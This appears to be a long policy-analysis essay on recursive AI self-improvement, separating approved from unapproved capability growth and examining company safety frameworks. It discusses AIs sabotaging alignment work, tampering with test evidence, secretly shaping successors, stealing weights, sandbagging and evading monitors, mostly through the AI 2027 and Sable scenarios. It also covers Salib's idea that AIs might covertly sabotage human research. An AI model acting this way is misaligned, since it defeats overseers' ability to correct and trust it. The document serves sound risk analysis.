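Suppose instead that both AIs share one reward function and get credit for the same paperclips. They could still want different things, because training doesn't reliably produce a system that wants whatever the reward measures. AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, just as the game player learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. AI2 may discover that casting paperclips is faster, and come to value casting. AI2 would then be an improvement according to the reward function but a disaster by AI1's standards.

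AI1 can easily copy its reward function, but the goals it actually learned are spread across billions of weights, and it may be no better than people at reading them. It would face the same problem if it modified itself instead of building a separate successor. In a forum reply, petersalib notes that the modified system might not share the original's goals, and that if it didn't, it wouldn't want to change back.

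According to Salib, whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that can improve itself will do so if it can't recognise the risk, but will wait if it recognises the risk and can't yet align the improved version.

| Order in which the capabilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
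|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

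One of these ratings looks wrong. An AI that learns first to recognise the risk, then to align successors, and last to improve itself has no reason to pause once it can improve itself. It should behave like the AIs in the last two rows, and Salib groups it with them later in his paper.

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved first. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better system could pursue different ones, which is enough to recognise the risk. It must also be very good at machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because an AI that shares your goals is only one of many capable AIs you could build. People fit this pattern, since almost anyone can follow the argument that a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can build a better one, and nobody has solved alignment. He adds that if alignment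 turned out to be the easy part, people would probably solve it too.

Salib therefore predicted that progress would stall at roughly human-level AI, "at least if AIs have their way". The continuing progress since 2024 doesn't refute him, because AIs haven't had their way. But models that can explain the danger of misaligned successors now spend much of their time helping to build successors, which fits his argument poorly. Claude agents' alignment research in 2026 also suggests that the gap between the two skills may be narrower than he assumed. However, people had supplied tests for the problems those agents worked on. An AI that wants to pass on its own aims has no such test, especially if it can't say precisely what its aims are.

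### Gans's economic model

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had reached a related conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The model is a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can seize the resources of anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power. If gaining power takes few enough resources compared with what the AI can seize, it keeps getting stronger until it owns everything.

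Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. If the paperclip maker switches on a power-seeking specialist, the specialist will be stronger and will put every resource into gaining more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore leaves the specialist off, because it can then make at least some paperclips.

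The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The paperclip maker is willing to switch on *research* AIs because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans's model therefore predicts restraint in seizing power but allows a good deal of capability growth. It offers little reassurance to anyone worried that the frozen model would train a better version of itself, unless that version stays as powerless as Gans's model assumes research AIs are.

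In his 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that the paperclip maker might give its specialist a goal such as "gather resources, hand them over and stop". He replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, and so would keep gathering. The second is that an AI could improve as a single, integrated mind and keep its original goal. He has no similar answer to this, and accepts that the paperclip catastrophe would then be possible again. Salib calls Gans's assumptions debatable and built his own argument to work without them.

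### How well the argument for restraint holds up

An AI can grow more capable without creating anything that has new goals. It can run more copies of itself, find faster chips, write better tools or train small, narrow models for particular jobs. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but he is less convinced about copies, because large groups often behave in ways that no member intended. And if AI1's goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend", each copy will try to maximise the metal it bends itself, which makes it a rival.

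Salib seems to overstate the rivalry between copies of an AI. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together even though they had separate tests to pass. Agents with self-centred goals can cooperate when it benefits each of them. Salib's argument may therefore apply less to copying than to any other form of unsanctioned growth.

An AI may also risk more by staying as it is, because developers retire old models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI expects its developer to replace it, which would leave a 10% chance of anyone pursuing its goal afterwards. It can build a successor that has a 30% chance of sharing that goal and is strong enough to achieve it. Building the successor gives the goal a better chance, even though the successor probably won't share it. Salib's AI waits until it has solved alignment, but this one has reason to build as soon as a successor offers better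 odds than being replaced. Salib does discuss replacement, but as a reason for AIs to stop people from building better models.

Rivals create similar pressure. Even if every AI would prefer that none improved, each might improve itself because it expects the others to. Salib answers that AIs could cooperate better than people do. They might show each other their code, or predict an exact copy's decisions from their own, and at first there might be very few of them. This could work among AIs, but human developers would still be racing, and one less cautious AI could overtake them all. Salib suggests that cautious AIs might then sabotage human research to slow it down. He presents this as a way humanity might be saved, but AIs secretly corrupting data and damaging hardware would already be a serious loss of control.

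A system may not reason like this at all, and this is the objection that best fits the 2026 evidence. Both sides assume an AI with lasting goals that it tries to protect from change. A model that aims only to score well on its current task has no reason to avoid creating a successor with different goals. If the task is to make training more efficient, it may produce a stronger model simply because that scores well. Salib's definition of self-improvement excludes systems with no model of their own goals, though he warns that people could use such systems to improve AI and calls this "a serious danger". The exclusion is reasonable in a reply to the classic argument, but it leaves out one of the more likely ways an AI could exceed its limits.

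His argument still gives a reason to expect less unsanctioned growth from capable, far-sighted AIs with goals of their own, mainly when they would have to retrain themselves or build a successor. It barely applies to AIs that copy themselves, expect to lose everything anyway, or are just trying to finish a job.

### What follows if the AI hesitates

If Salib is right, sanctioned growth accounts for a larger share of the total risk. In the worked example from the probability model, the sanctioned branch contributed 0.025 of a total risk of 0.030, or 83%. If reluctance to build successors halves the chance that a held system escapes and grows, the unsanctioned branch falls from 0.005 to 0.0025, and the sanctioned share rises to 91%. The risk from approved programmes stays at 0.025, because the AI's reluctance doesn't stop a committee from approving the next generation.

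Developers have reasons to keep improving AI where the AI would stop. They face competitors, and they don't lose anything if a new model abandons the old one's goals, as long as they think the new goals are good. Salib himself warns that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels directly.

A developer may also unintentionally train away a model's reluctance to work on its successor. A reluctant model will score badly in training that rewards finishing AI research tasks, and a company would probably treat the reluctance as a fault to correct. After several approved generations, the models doing the research would have learned not to hesitate. If the committee then froze such a model, it could no longer rely on the model's caution to stop it from building a successor.

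## Cases that cross the line between the two pathways

If a company trains the reluctance out of its models and later loses control of a frozen one, it has had both sanctioned and unsanctioned growth, and its own approvals made the escape easier. Cases like this make the two pathways harder to separate. Here is how the classifying questions about approval, knowledge and the ability to stop apply to six difficult cases.

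| Case | Did someone with authority approve? | Did they know in substance? | Could they still stop it? | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved research agent secretly shapes its successor | Yes | Yes, except for the successor's aims | Until the successor can resist | Sanctioned |
| Agents run unapproved on the developer's own hardware | No | No | Yes, if someone notices in time | Unsanctioned |
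| A team exceeds what its leadership approved | Up to the limit | The team did, the leadership didn't | Yes | Sanctioned up to the limit, neither beyond it |
| Approval becomes a formality | On paper | Less and less | In principle | Sanctioned, then unsanctioned |
| An AI persuades its developers to free it | Yes, unless it coerced them | Depends on what it hid | Until it is out of reach | Sanctioned only if they understood what growth they were allowing |
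| A company approves growth that its government has forbidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sanctioned but illegal |

### The reasoning behind the table

Suppose a committee approves a new model, and the agent preparing the training data slants the data so that the model will share the agent's aims. Although nobody approved the slanting, the growth in capability is still sanctioned, because the committee knew in substance what growth it was approving. If the agent also hid how capable the new model was, the committee approved a weaker model than the one it got, and the extra capability is unsanctioned.

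Agents running without approval on the developer's own machines are easier to classify, since extra copies count as capability growth even if none of them trains anything. It is harder to see where the approved work ends. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a list of the group's policy work, describes the danger of AI systems becoming users of other AI systems, in self-reinforcing loops outside human control. Suppose an agent has permission to start ten helpers, each of those starts ten more, and each of the new ones starts another ten. The permission covers only ten of the resulting 1,110 helpers.

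Suppose the leadership approves a one-month training run and the team quietly keeps it going for three. The growth in the last two months fits neither category, because the leadership didn't approve it and "unsanctioned" covers only growth that an AI system brings about. In practice the case is closer to sanctioned growth, since people deliberately strengthened a system they trusted, and limits on the AI would not have stopped them. If the leadership finds out and decides to keep the stronger model, it has approved that model from then on.

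Approval can become a formality without anyone breaking a rule. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, people need several days to double-check what an AI researcher does in one. If "several" means three, the reviewers are 20 days of work behind after 30 days. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* explains how such a gap could become permanent. People depend on AI assistance to keep up with the AIs they oversee, and if they fall too far behind, they lose that assistance.

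Approvers don't have to follow every experiment. If they did, hardly any large company could approve anything. Capability growth stays sanctioned as long as the approvers know roughly what is being trained and how capable it will be. Once they no longer know this, their signatures don't count as approval. Nobody could name the exact day this happens, but a committee that hasn't refused or changed anything for months should worry that it already has.

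An AI that talks its developers into freeing it gains access at first, not capability. A committee that agrees to connect a model to the internet has not agreed to let it train a successor. If the committee does agree to further training after the AI has lied to it, whether the growth is sanctioned depends on what the lie was about. The growth is still sanctioned if the AI lied about its aims, as in the approved programme, but not if it lied about the training itself, because then the committee didn't know in substance what it was approving. Agreement obtained by blackmail wouldn't count as approval either.

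In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Suppose a government made such a limit law and a company knowingly exceeded it. The company's programme would be forbidden but still sanctioned, because the definition refers to authority at the developer. An internal monitor that reports to the company's leadership would not help, because the leadership already knows. Somebody outside the company would have to find out and intervene.

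### How one pathway turns into the other

Approved training can give a misaligned system the skills it needs to escape. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches a model called Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. The company's safety team later finds that Agent-1's successor, Agent-2, might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company keeps Agent-2 in-house and uses it to speed up research on the next model.

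The worked example gave a held system the same chance of escape no matter when the company stopped. Suppose instead that the chance is 5% if the committee stops after the third generation and 60% if it stops after the fifth. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk is about 0.026 for the early stop and 0.040 for the late one. If the committee approved every misaligned system, the total risk would be 0.050, so stopping late removes less than half as much risk as stopping early.

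A hidden breach can also lead to approved growth. An AI that gains access to its own test results can alter them, and a committee that trusts the results will then approve an expansion it would otherwise have refused. The breach needn't make the AI more capable, since the added capability comes from the expansion the company carries out.

Suppose that, in the original worked example, one in five of the misaligned systems that the company would have caught tampers with the evidence first. The chance of misjudgement rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The sanctioned branch rises from 0.025 to 0.030, and the unsanctioned branch falls from 0.005 to 0.004 because the company now holds fewer systems. A failure of containment caused these changes, although anyone reading the results would blame the committee's judgement. Stronger containment can therefore help on the sanctioned pathway too, if it protects the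 tests and logs the committee relies on.

### Where control is lost in two scenarios

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its research with a series of models. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is misaligned and knows it. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because the company will let it design the next model, Agent-5, as long as it keeps looking aligned. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

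In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves Agent-4's work on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario has two endings. In the one where the race continues, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem.

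Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The company deploys Agent-5 internally "after some debate", and Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees encouraging evidence and no alarming evidence. In the scenario, Agent-5 is very good at ordinary lobbying and office politics, and its audience already wants to believe it, so it doesn't need superhuman persuasion. People could probably still shut it down in late 2027, but December is probably the last month when they have a plausible chance of keeping control. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but it almost always gets it.

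This case combines the approved programme with the secretly shaped successor. Agent-4's sabotage was unauthorised, but people approved the growth that made the catastrophe possible. The committee's approvals still matter when it approves the model that later reduces them to a formality.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a different case. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic approves an overnight run of its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematics. Sable assigns about 13,000 parallel trains of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to gather knowledge and improve its own thinking. Its reasoning changes so much that Galvanic's safety mechanisms no longer detect dangerous thoughts.

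Sable knows that the engineers will train it further on whatever thinking solved the problems, so it thinks in a way that will make the training strengthen its plans. It also leaves the most famous problem unsolved to avoid attention. The engineers like the results and apply the update. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, where copies of it begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips that Galvanic doesn't control.

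Galvanic loses its power to shut Sable down at this point, although its staff had approved the run, the update and the release. They didn't know what the update would do or that an unmonitored copy existed. Sable later replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with weights of its own design, and Galvanic releases that model to the public. Galvanic approved the release of Sable-mini, not of the different system Sable had put in its place, so the growth that matters most here is unsanctioned.

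The 2,000 chips are 1% of what Sable used overnight, so it faces the same shortage that slowed the escaped copy in the growth model. But the book attributes Sable's delay in rebuilding itself to the risk that doing so would change its goals, which is Salib's argument for restraint. Sable can rebuild itself without that risk only about three years after the overnight run, long after people have lost control. While it holds off on improving itself, it still steals, spreads and gains influence.

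A video retelling of the story moves it further towards unsanctioned growth. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes made for the video, partly to bring Sable closer to current AI. In the video, Sable trains its own weights directly instead of influencing an update that the engineers apply, so nobody at Galvanic could be said to have approved that growth, even unknowingly.

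OpenBrain had a memo, a debate and a vote, and two people voting differently would have changed the result. Galvanic's staff never knew they had a decision to make. They needed better protection for Sable's weights and an alarm that still worked when Sable's thinking changed.

Neither story is evidence that events will go this way. Yudkowsky and Soares call the details of their story speculative and predict only its ending, in which humanity loses if the race to superintelligence continues. *AI 2027* also presents its story as one possible future among many. In both stories, the AIs do much of their reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its story would be more optimistic if the AIs still reasoned mostly in honest English. METR found in early 2026 that the best models still had to reason in ordinary language on hard problems, so a real company in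 OpenBrain's position might get a much clearer warning.

### Handing over the research

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AIs to do most of the work of developing better AIs, while people read reports and check that the AIs are still on task. She imagines a head of research who is still reading one AI-written report on the next model when another arrives. The reports describe two years of work done in two weeks, using approaches that even leading experts don't understand. She believes the public would try to stop this if it understood the plan, and she wants regulation.

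Piper dates the plan to "next spring", which seems too early for full automation. She also quotes OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, which is March 2028. The later date doesn't affect her main argument that companies can't have hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and also have people who understand what they are all doing.

A company that carried out this plan would deliberately turn approval into a formality. The later growth would be unsanctioned under the definition used here, even though no AI had escaped and the leaders might argue that they had approved the whole process in advance, and any models it produced. A leader who approves "whatever the AIs build next" doesn't know how much computing power the eighth generation will need or roughly what it will be able to do. The leaders would have chosen not to look, and they would still be responsible for the growth.

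People could also drift into the same position without planning to. O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, in notes from a research project at the virtual AI Safety Camp, call this "takeover from within". In their scenario, people and an AI work together towards a goal, such as a company's profits. As the AI becomes more capable, the people rely more on its decisions, until those nominally in charge do what it tells them. The AI might manipulate them into this, or it might just keep giving good advice. A reader replying to the notes thought it would probably be quite easy to train a model to predict what the human members do, so it takes few assumptions to conclude that such a partnership is unstable.

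An AI can take over from within without escaping or anyone voting to hand it power. Each decision to follow its advice can be sensible, and people keep giving their approval, but the AI comes to make the decisions they approve. A committee could check for this by sometimes making its own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, though if the two differed, it would still have to decide which to trust.

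The companies reply that people remain in charge. OpenAI says its staff set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue and whether to proceed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failing 75% of one kind of complex coding task. OpenAI described people as "still central to AI development". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and thinks it could happen by accident or by design.

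OpenAI has also shown that it can stop some of its work. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research systems, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it further restricted its Astra model because of early evidence of critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved much of their work to training and experiments with other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. People were plainly still deciding how to use the computing power.

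This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the handover has already happened. Piper is claiming something about where the companies are heading, and OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know that letting AIs take charge is unwanted and unwise, but have no better plan for superintelligence (Mowshowitz, 2026). He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence.

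Narayanan, who earlier objected to putting probabilities on AI catastrophe, is less worried about automating individual tasks. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. This would slow research, which he thinks is good because it leaves enough points for human oversight. He accepts that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break this balance, and thinks such a loop is a better target for regulation than a threshold of computing power. If he is right, takeover from within isn't inevitable, but becomes much more likely when a company treats every remaining human task as a bottleneck to remove.

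### Whether the division is artificial

The main objection to separating the pathways is that a misaligned system will take whichever route is open. Agent-4 stays in its data centre because it expects promotion. If the committee had voted to freeze it, it might have tried to escape in pursuit of the same aims. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, departs from *AI 2027* where OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and explores the possibility that Agent-4 resists. According to this objection, the company's decision determines which label applies, but the underlying danger is always misalignment.

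Much of this is correct. The labels describe how a system becomes more capable, so we can't use them to sort AIs into two kinds. The risks also aren't independent, since better judgement led to more escapes in the worked example. If a clever system can choose between the routes, closing only one may achieve much less than a calculation with fixed probabilities suggests.

Because a system can switch routes, developers need to know what it takes to block each one, and securing one doesn't secure the other. OpenBrain's committee needed better evidence and the willingness to act on it. If it had then frozen Agent-4, it would also have needed limits that Agent-4 couldn't break.

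The objection also assumes a system that plans well ahead. The agents in the summer of 2026 mostly seemed to be trying to finish or cheat on their tests, and they showed little sign of weighing an escape against waiting for promotion. For systems like these, the pathways differ because people make different mistakes on each. A committee can overrate a system's alignment on the sanctioned pathway, and staff can leave a gap in the limits around it on the unsanctioned one.

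Other ways of dividing the field also have borderline cases. Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, separates catastrophes in which a model runs without the developer's safety measures from those in which the measures are in place but insufficient. He counts unauthorised use by employees, or even by senior leaders, as a rogue deployment, so his categories don't match sanctioned and unsanctioned growth. Joe Collman, commenting on the post, doubted that anyone could always distinguish an inadequate safeguard from one the AI had subverted. Galvanic's alarm fits either description. It failed because Sable's thinking changed, and Sable began changing its thinking before it had any plan to escape.

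## What company safety frameworks and laws require for each pathway

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to the safeguards the company must have. In a real company, the committee in the approved programme would work from a document like this. All three frameworks have a threshold for AI that does AI research. They also once had one for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own, but each company has since dropped or demoted it.

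### The three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, numbered 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI announced the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It was preparing another version by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

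| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | AI could replace all its researchers, or AI progress doubles | High: like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation, or progress five times as fast for several months | Progress well above historical rates, or full automation of a research team (2025 wording) | Mainly sanctioned |
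| Autonomy or evading oversight | AI in a position to commit sabotage with irreversible results | Under study, with no threshold | A tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Both |
| What crossing the research threshold triggers | Security research, full logging, alignment assessments, risk reports | High: security controls. Critical: a halt until standards exist | Security and deployment safeguards | Both |
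| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | Sanctioned |
| Purely internal use | Covered if the risk significantly exceeds that of earlier models | Covered in part | Covered for large-scale use in AI research | Both |

Anthropic's research threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic then plans to fund ambitious research on security, log all critical AI development and search the logs with AI, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its own attempts to defeat its products' safeguards, and publish risk reports on all of this.

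The logging would help most against unsanctioned growth, because a frozen model that trained a successor on spare machines would leave traces. Anthropic intends to look for worrying behaviour by AI systems as well as by staff. The searches should also cover training data that doesn't fit Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, so they might catch a research agent secretly shaping its successor on an approved run. The alignment assessments address the risk of misjudging a model's alignment.

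Much of the security research is about people stealing model weights, which is not part of either pathway. Protecting weights from a foreign government also makes it harder for a model to copy them out, but Anthropic noted in its May 2025 revision that the danger at its lower research threshold generally came from AI systems committing sabotage inside the company and did not depend on anyone stealing weights.

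None of the five plans obliges Anthropic to stop. The next column of the same table, which lists recommendations for the whole industry, sets a much more demanding standard. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that its models have not picked up dangerous goals, and should treat its own evidence as suspect because AI systems may have manipulated it. The committee in the approved programme needed almost exactly that. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

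Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will wait until it can match them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is two months behind, as in *AI 2027*. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but a committee could decide to continue without breaking any rule.

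OpenAI's written rule is stricter. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI has not worked out what safeguards would suffice for Critical self-improvement, and its framework requires it to halt further development until it has. This is the clearest rule in the three frameworks for stopping sanctioned growth. It applies whether or not the model seems aligned, so a committee that had misjudged the model's aims would still have to stop development.

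However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework sets conditions for this exception, including that OpenAI publicly admit to making it, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version, puts misalignment and AI research in a single risk area. This makes sense for the frozen model, which needed to be good at research and at hiding it. Google DeepMind (2025) says the new "tracked" levels are meant to help it spot and evaluate potential risks. The tracked level for misalignment covers stealth (a model's ability to get around oversight) and situational awareness (its ability to work out and use the details of where it is running).

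### The missing threshold for self-copying

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". In October 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint that would only prompt further tests, reasoning that the capabilities it had in mind did not call for stronger protection. The current table of thresholds has no entry for it. OpenAI's first framework had a category called model autonomy, which covered an AI's ability to survive and copy itself, but the 2025 version moved replication to a list of research topics. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a level for a model that could rent hardware and run more copies of itself, but the company has since removed it.

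The companies had reasons for giving such a threshold low priority, and METR had done the same. The research thresholds partly serve the same purpose, because a model that can't do good AI research can't train a better version of itself, with or without permission. A company that tested the frozen model for research ability would have had some warning.

A research threshold gives no warning of growth through more copies or pooled effort, which is the only kind of growth the agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved. A framework without a replication threshold has to cover such cases under another category.

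Anthropic's other heading, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate capacity for acting on its own and for subterfuge. The threshold applies once such a system could plausibly commit irreversible sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

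This threshold serves both pathways well, because a model that corrupts the committee's evidence leads to a bad approval, and one that evades monitoring can gain capabilities without any approval. The threshold also applies sensibly early, since the harm only has to be plausible and nobody has to show that the model wants to cause it. For systems that meet it, Anthropic promises to describe their capabilities, inclinations and monitoring in its risk reports. It expects to be able to argue that sabotage won't happen, but doesn't guarantee it.

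### Where the rules assume good judgement

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If they accept that AI like theirs poses a high risk, but justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models would pose it anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect much of the board, must also approve.

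So the policy requires extra people to be involved when the company knows it is doing something dangerous. But with misjudged alignment, the leaders of the approved programme thought the risk was low, and under Anthropic's rules two signatures would have been enough for every generation.

Anthropic's rule for internal models depends on a similar assumption. The company must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models, so the requirement wouldn't apply if the company wrongly thought the model was safe. Anthropic has partly fixed this through its periodic risk reports, which appear every three to six months and must cover any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research, however safe it seems. Later generations of the approved programme would meet that description. But the report could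 come out months after the model started work, so Anthropic would be reviewing a decision it had already made.

OpenAI's arrangement has more layers but is no more independent. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds that High cyber capability probably triggers safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company. High self-improvement capability triggers only security controls. This may change in the framework's next version, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) discusses the growing risks of developing and testing models internally.

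Google DeepMind extended its approach to internal use in September 2025, reasoning that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk", as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. The extension applies to its advanced levels for AI research, where it matters most for both pathways. The new governance section is thin, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

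Anthropic's rule on external review is the strongest check on a company's judgement in any of these documents. When a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. The reviewer can publicly disagree with Anthropic but can't stop it from going ahead. Anthropic may not choose reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice.

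### Why nobody can say when RSI has begun

Unsanctioned growth involves an event that people could in principle identify. A frozen model departs from its "authorised constraints", in the Institute for Security and Technology's phrase, when it starts its first training run. The approved programme has no such event because each step was authorised. Its engineers began with an AI that completed lines of code, then used agents that ran experiments, and at some point agents that also chose them. A company therefore needs a measure other than departures from authority to tell when ordinary AI-assisted development has become RSI.

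Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research capability several times. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatic acceleration. By February 2026 it was finding the lower level hard to rule out, and Anthropic (2026) admitted that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its new policy that month referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company explained that it meant progress. It revised the definition again in July. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

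The difference between progress and productivity is large. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. Because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must run three times as fast as before.

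In the growth equation from earlier, if λ is 0.5, progress rises with the square root of the research workforce. Tripling progress then takes nine times the workforce, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A company's AI systems could do seven times as much research as its entire human staff, for a total of eight times the old workforce, and the company would still be below the threshold, though most people would probably say that AI was doing the research by then.

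The July revision also settled how to count AI's contribution when progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose a company's progress would have fallen to 60% of its best earlier rate without AI tools, and AI doubles it to 120%, so that AI is responsible for half the progress. This doesn't meet Anthropic's threshold, because progress must be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest extended rate ever seen without it. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace may stay steady, whereas RSI would keep speeding up. That is fair as an account of RSI, but a company in this position couldn't stop using AI for research without losing half its progress, and its committee would feel pressure to keep using it whether or not progress was accelerating.

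It is also hard to tell what caused a speedup. A company might speed up because it hired people or bought chips, so Anthropic also asks whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97, just under a doubling, from the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

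Any measure of pace also lags, because benchmark scores reflect research finished months earlier. Anthropic's rule accounts for this by counting a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its newest model that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

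Acting on a forecast is the right way to deal with late evidence, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had METR leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. The omitted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's forecast led it to say that the threshold had been met, and it had little obvious reason to exaggerate that. If it had reached the more convenient conclusion that the threshold had not been met, nobody outside the company could have told whether the forecast was honest.

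OpenAI's Critical threshold is easier to state and applies considerably later. It is met when AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years of progress could occur before the rule applied. That is right if "several" means about seven months, which at five times the 2024 pace is 35 months of progress, but three months would be only 15. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines a generation's worth of improvement.

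OpenAI can answer the criticism that its Critical threshold would be met too late, because a superhuman AI research scientist would also meet it, with no waiting period. But someone would have to decide whether a system is superhuman.

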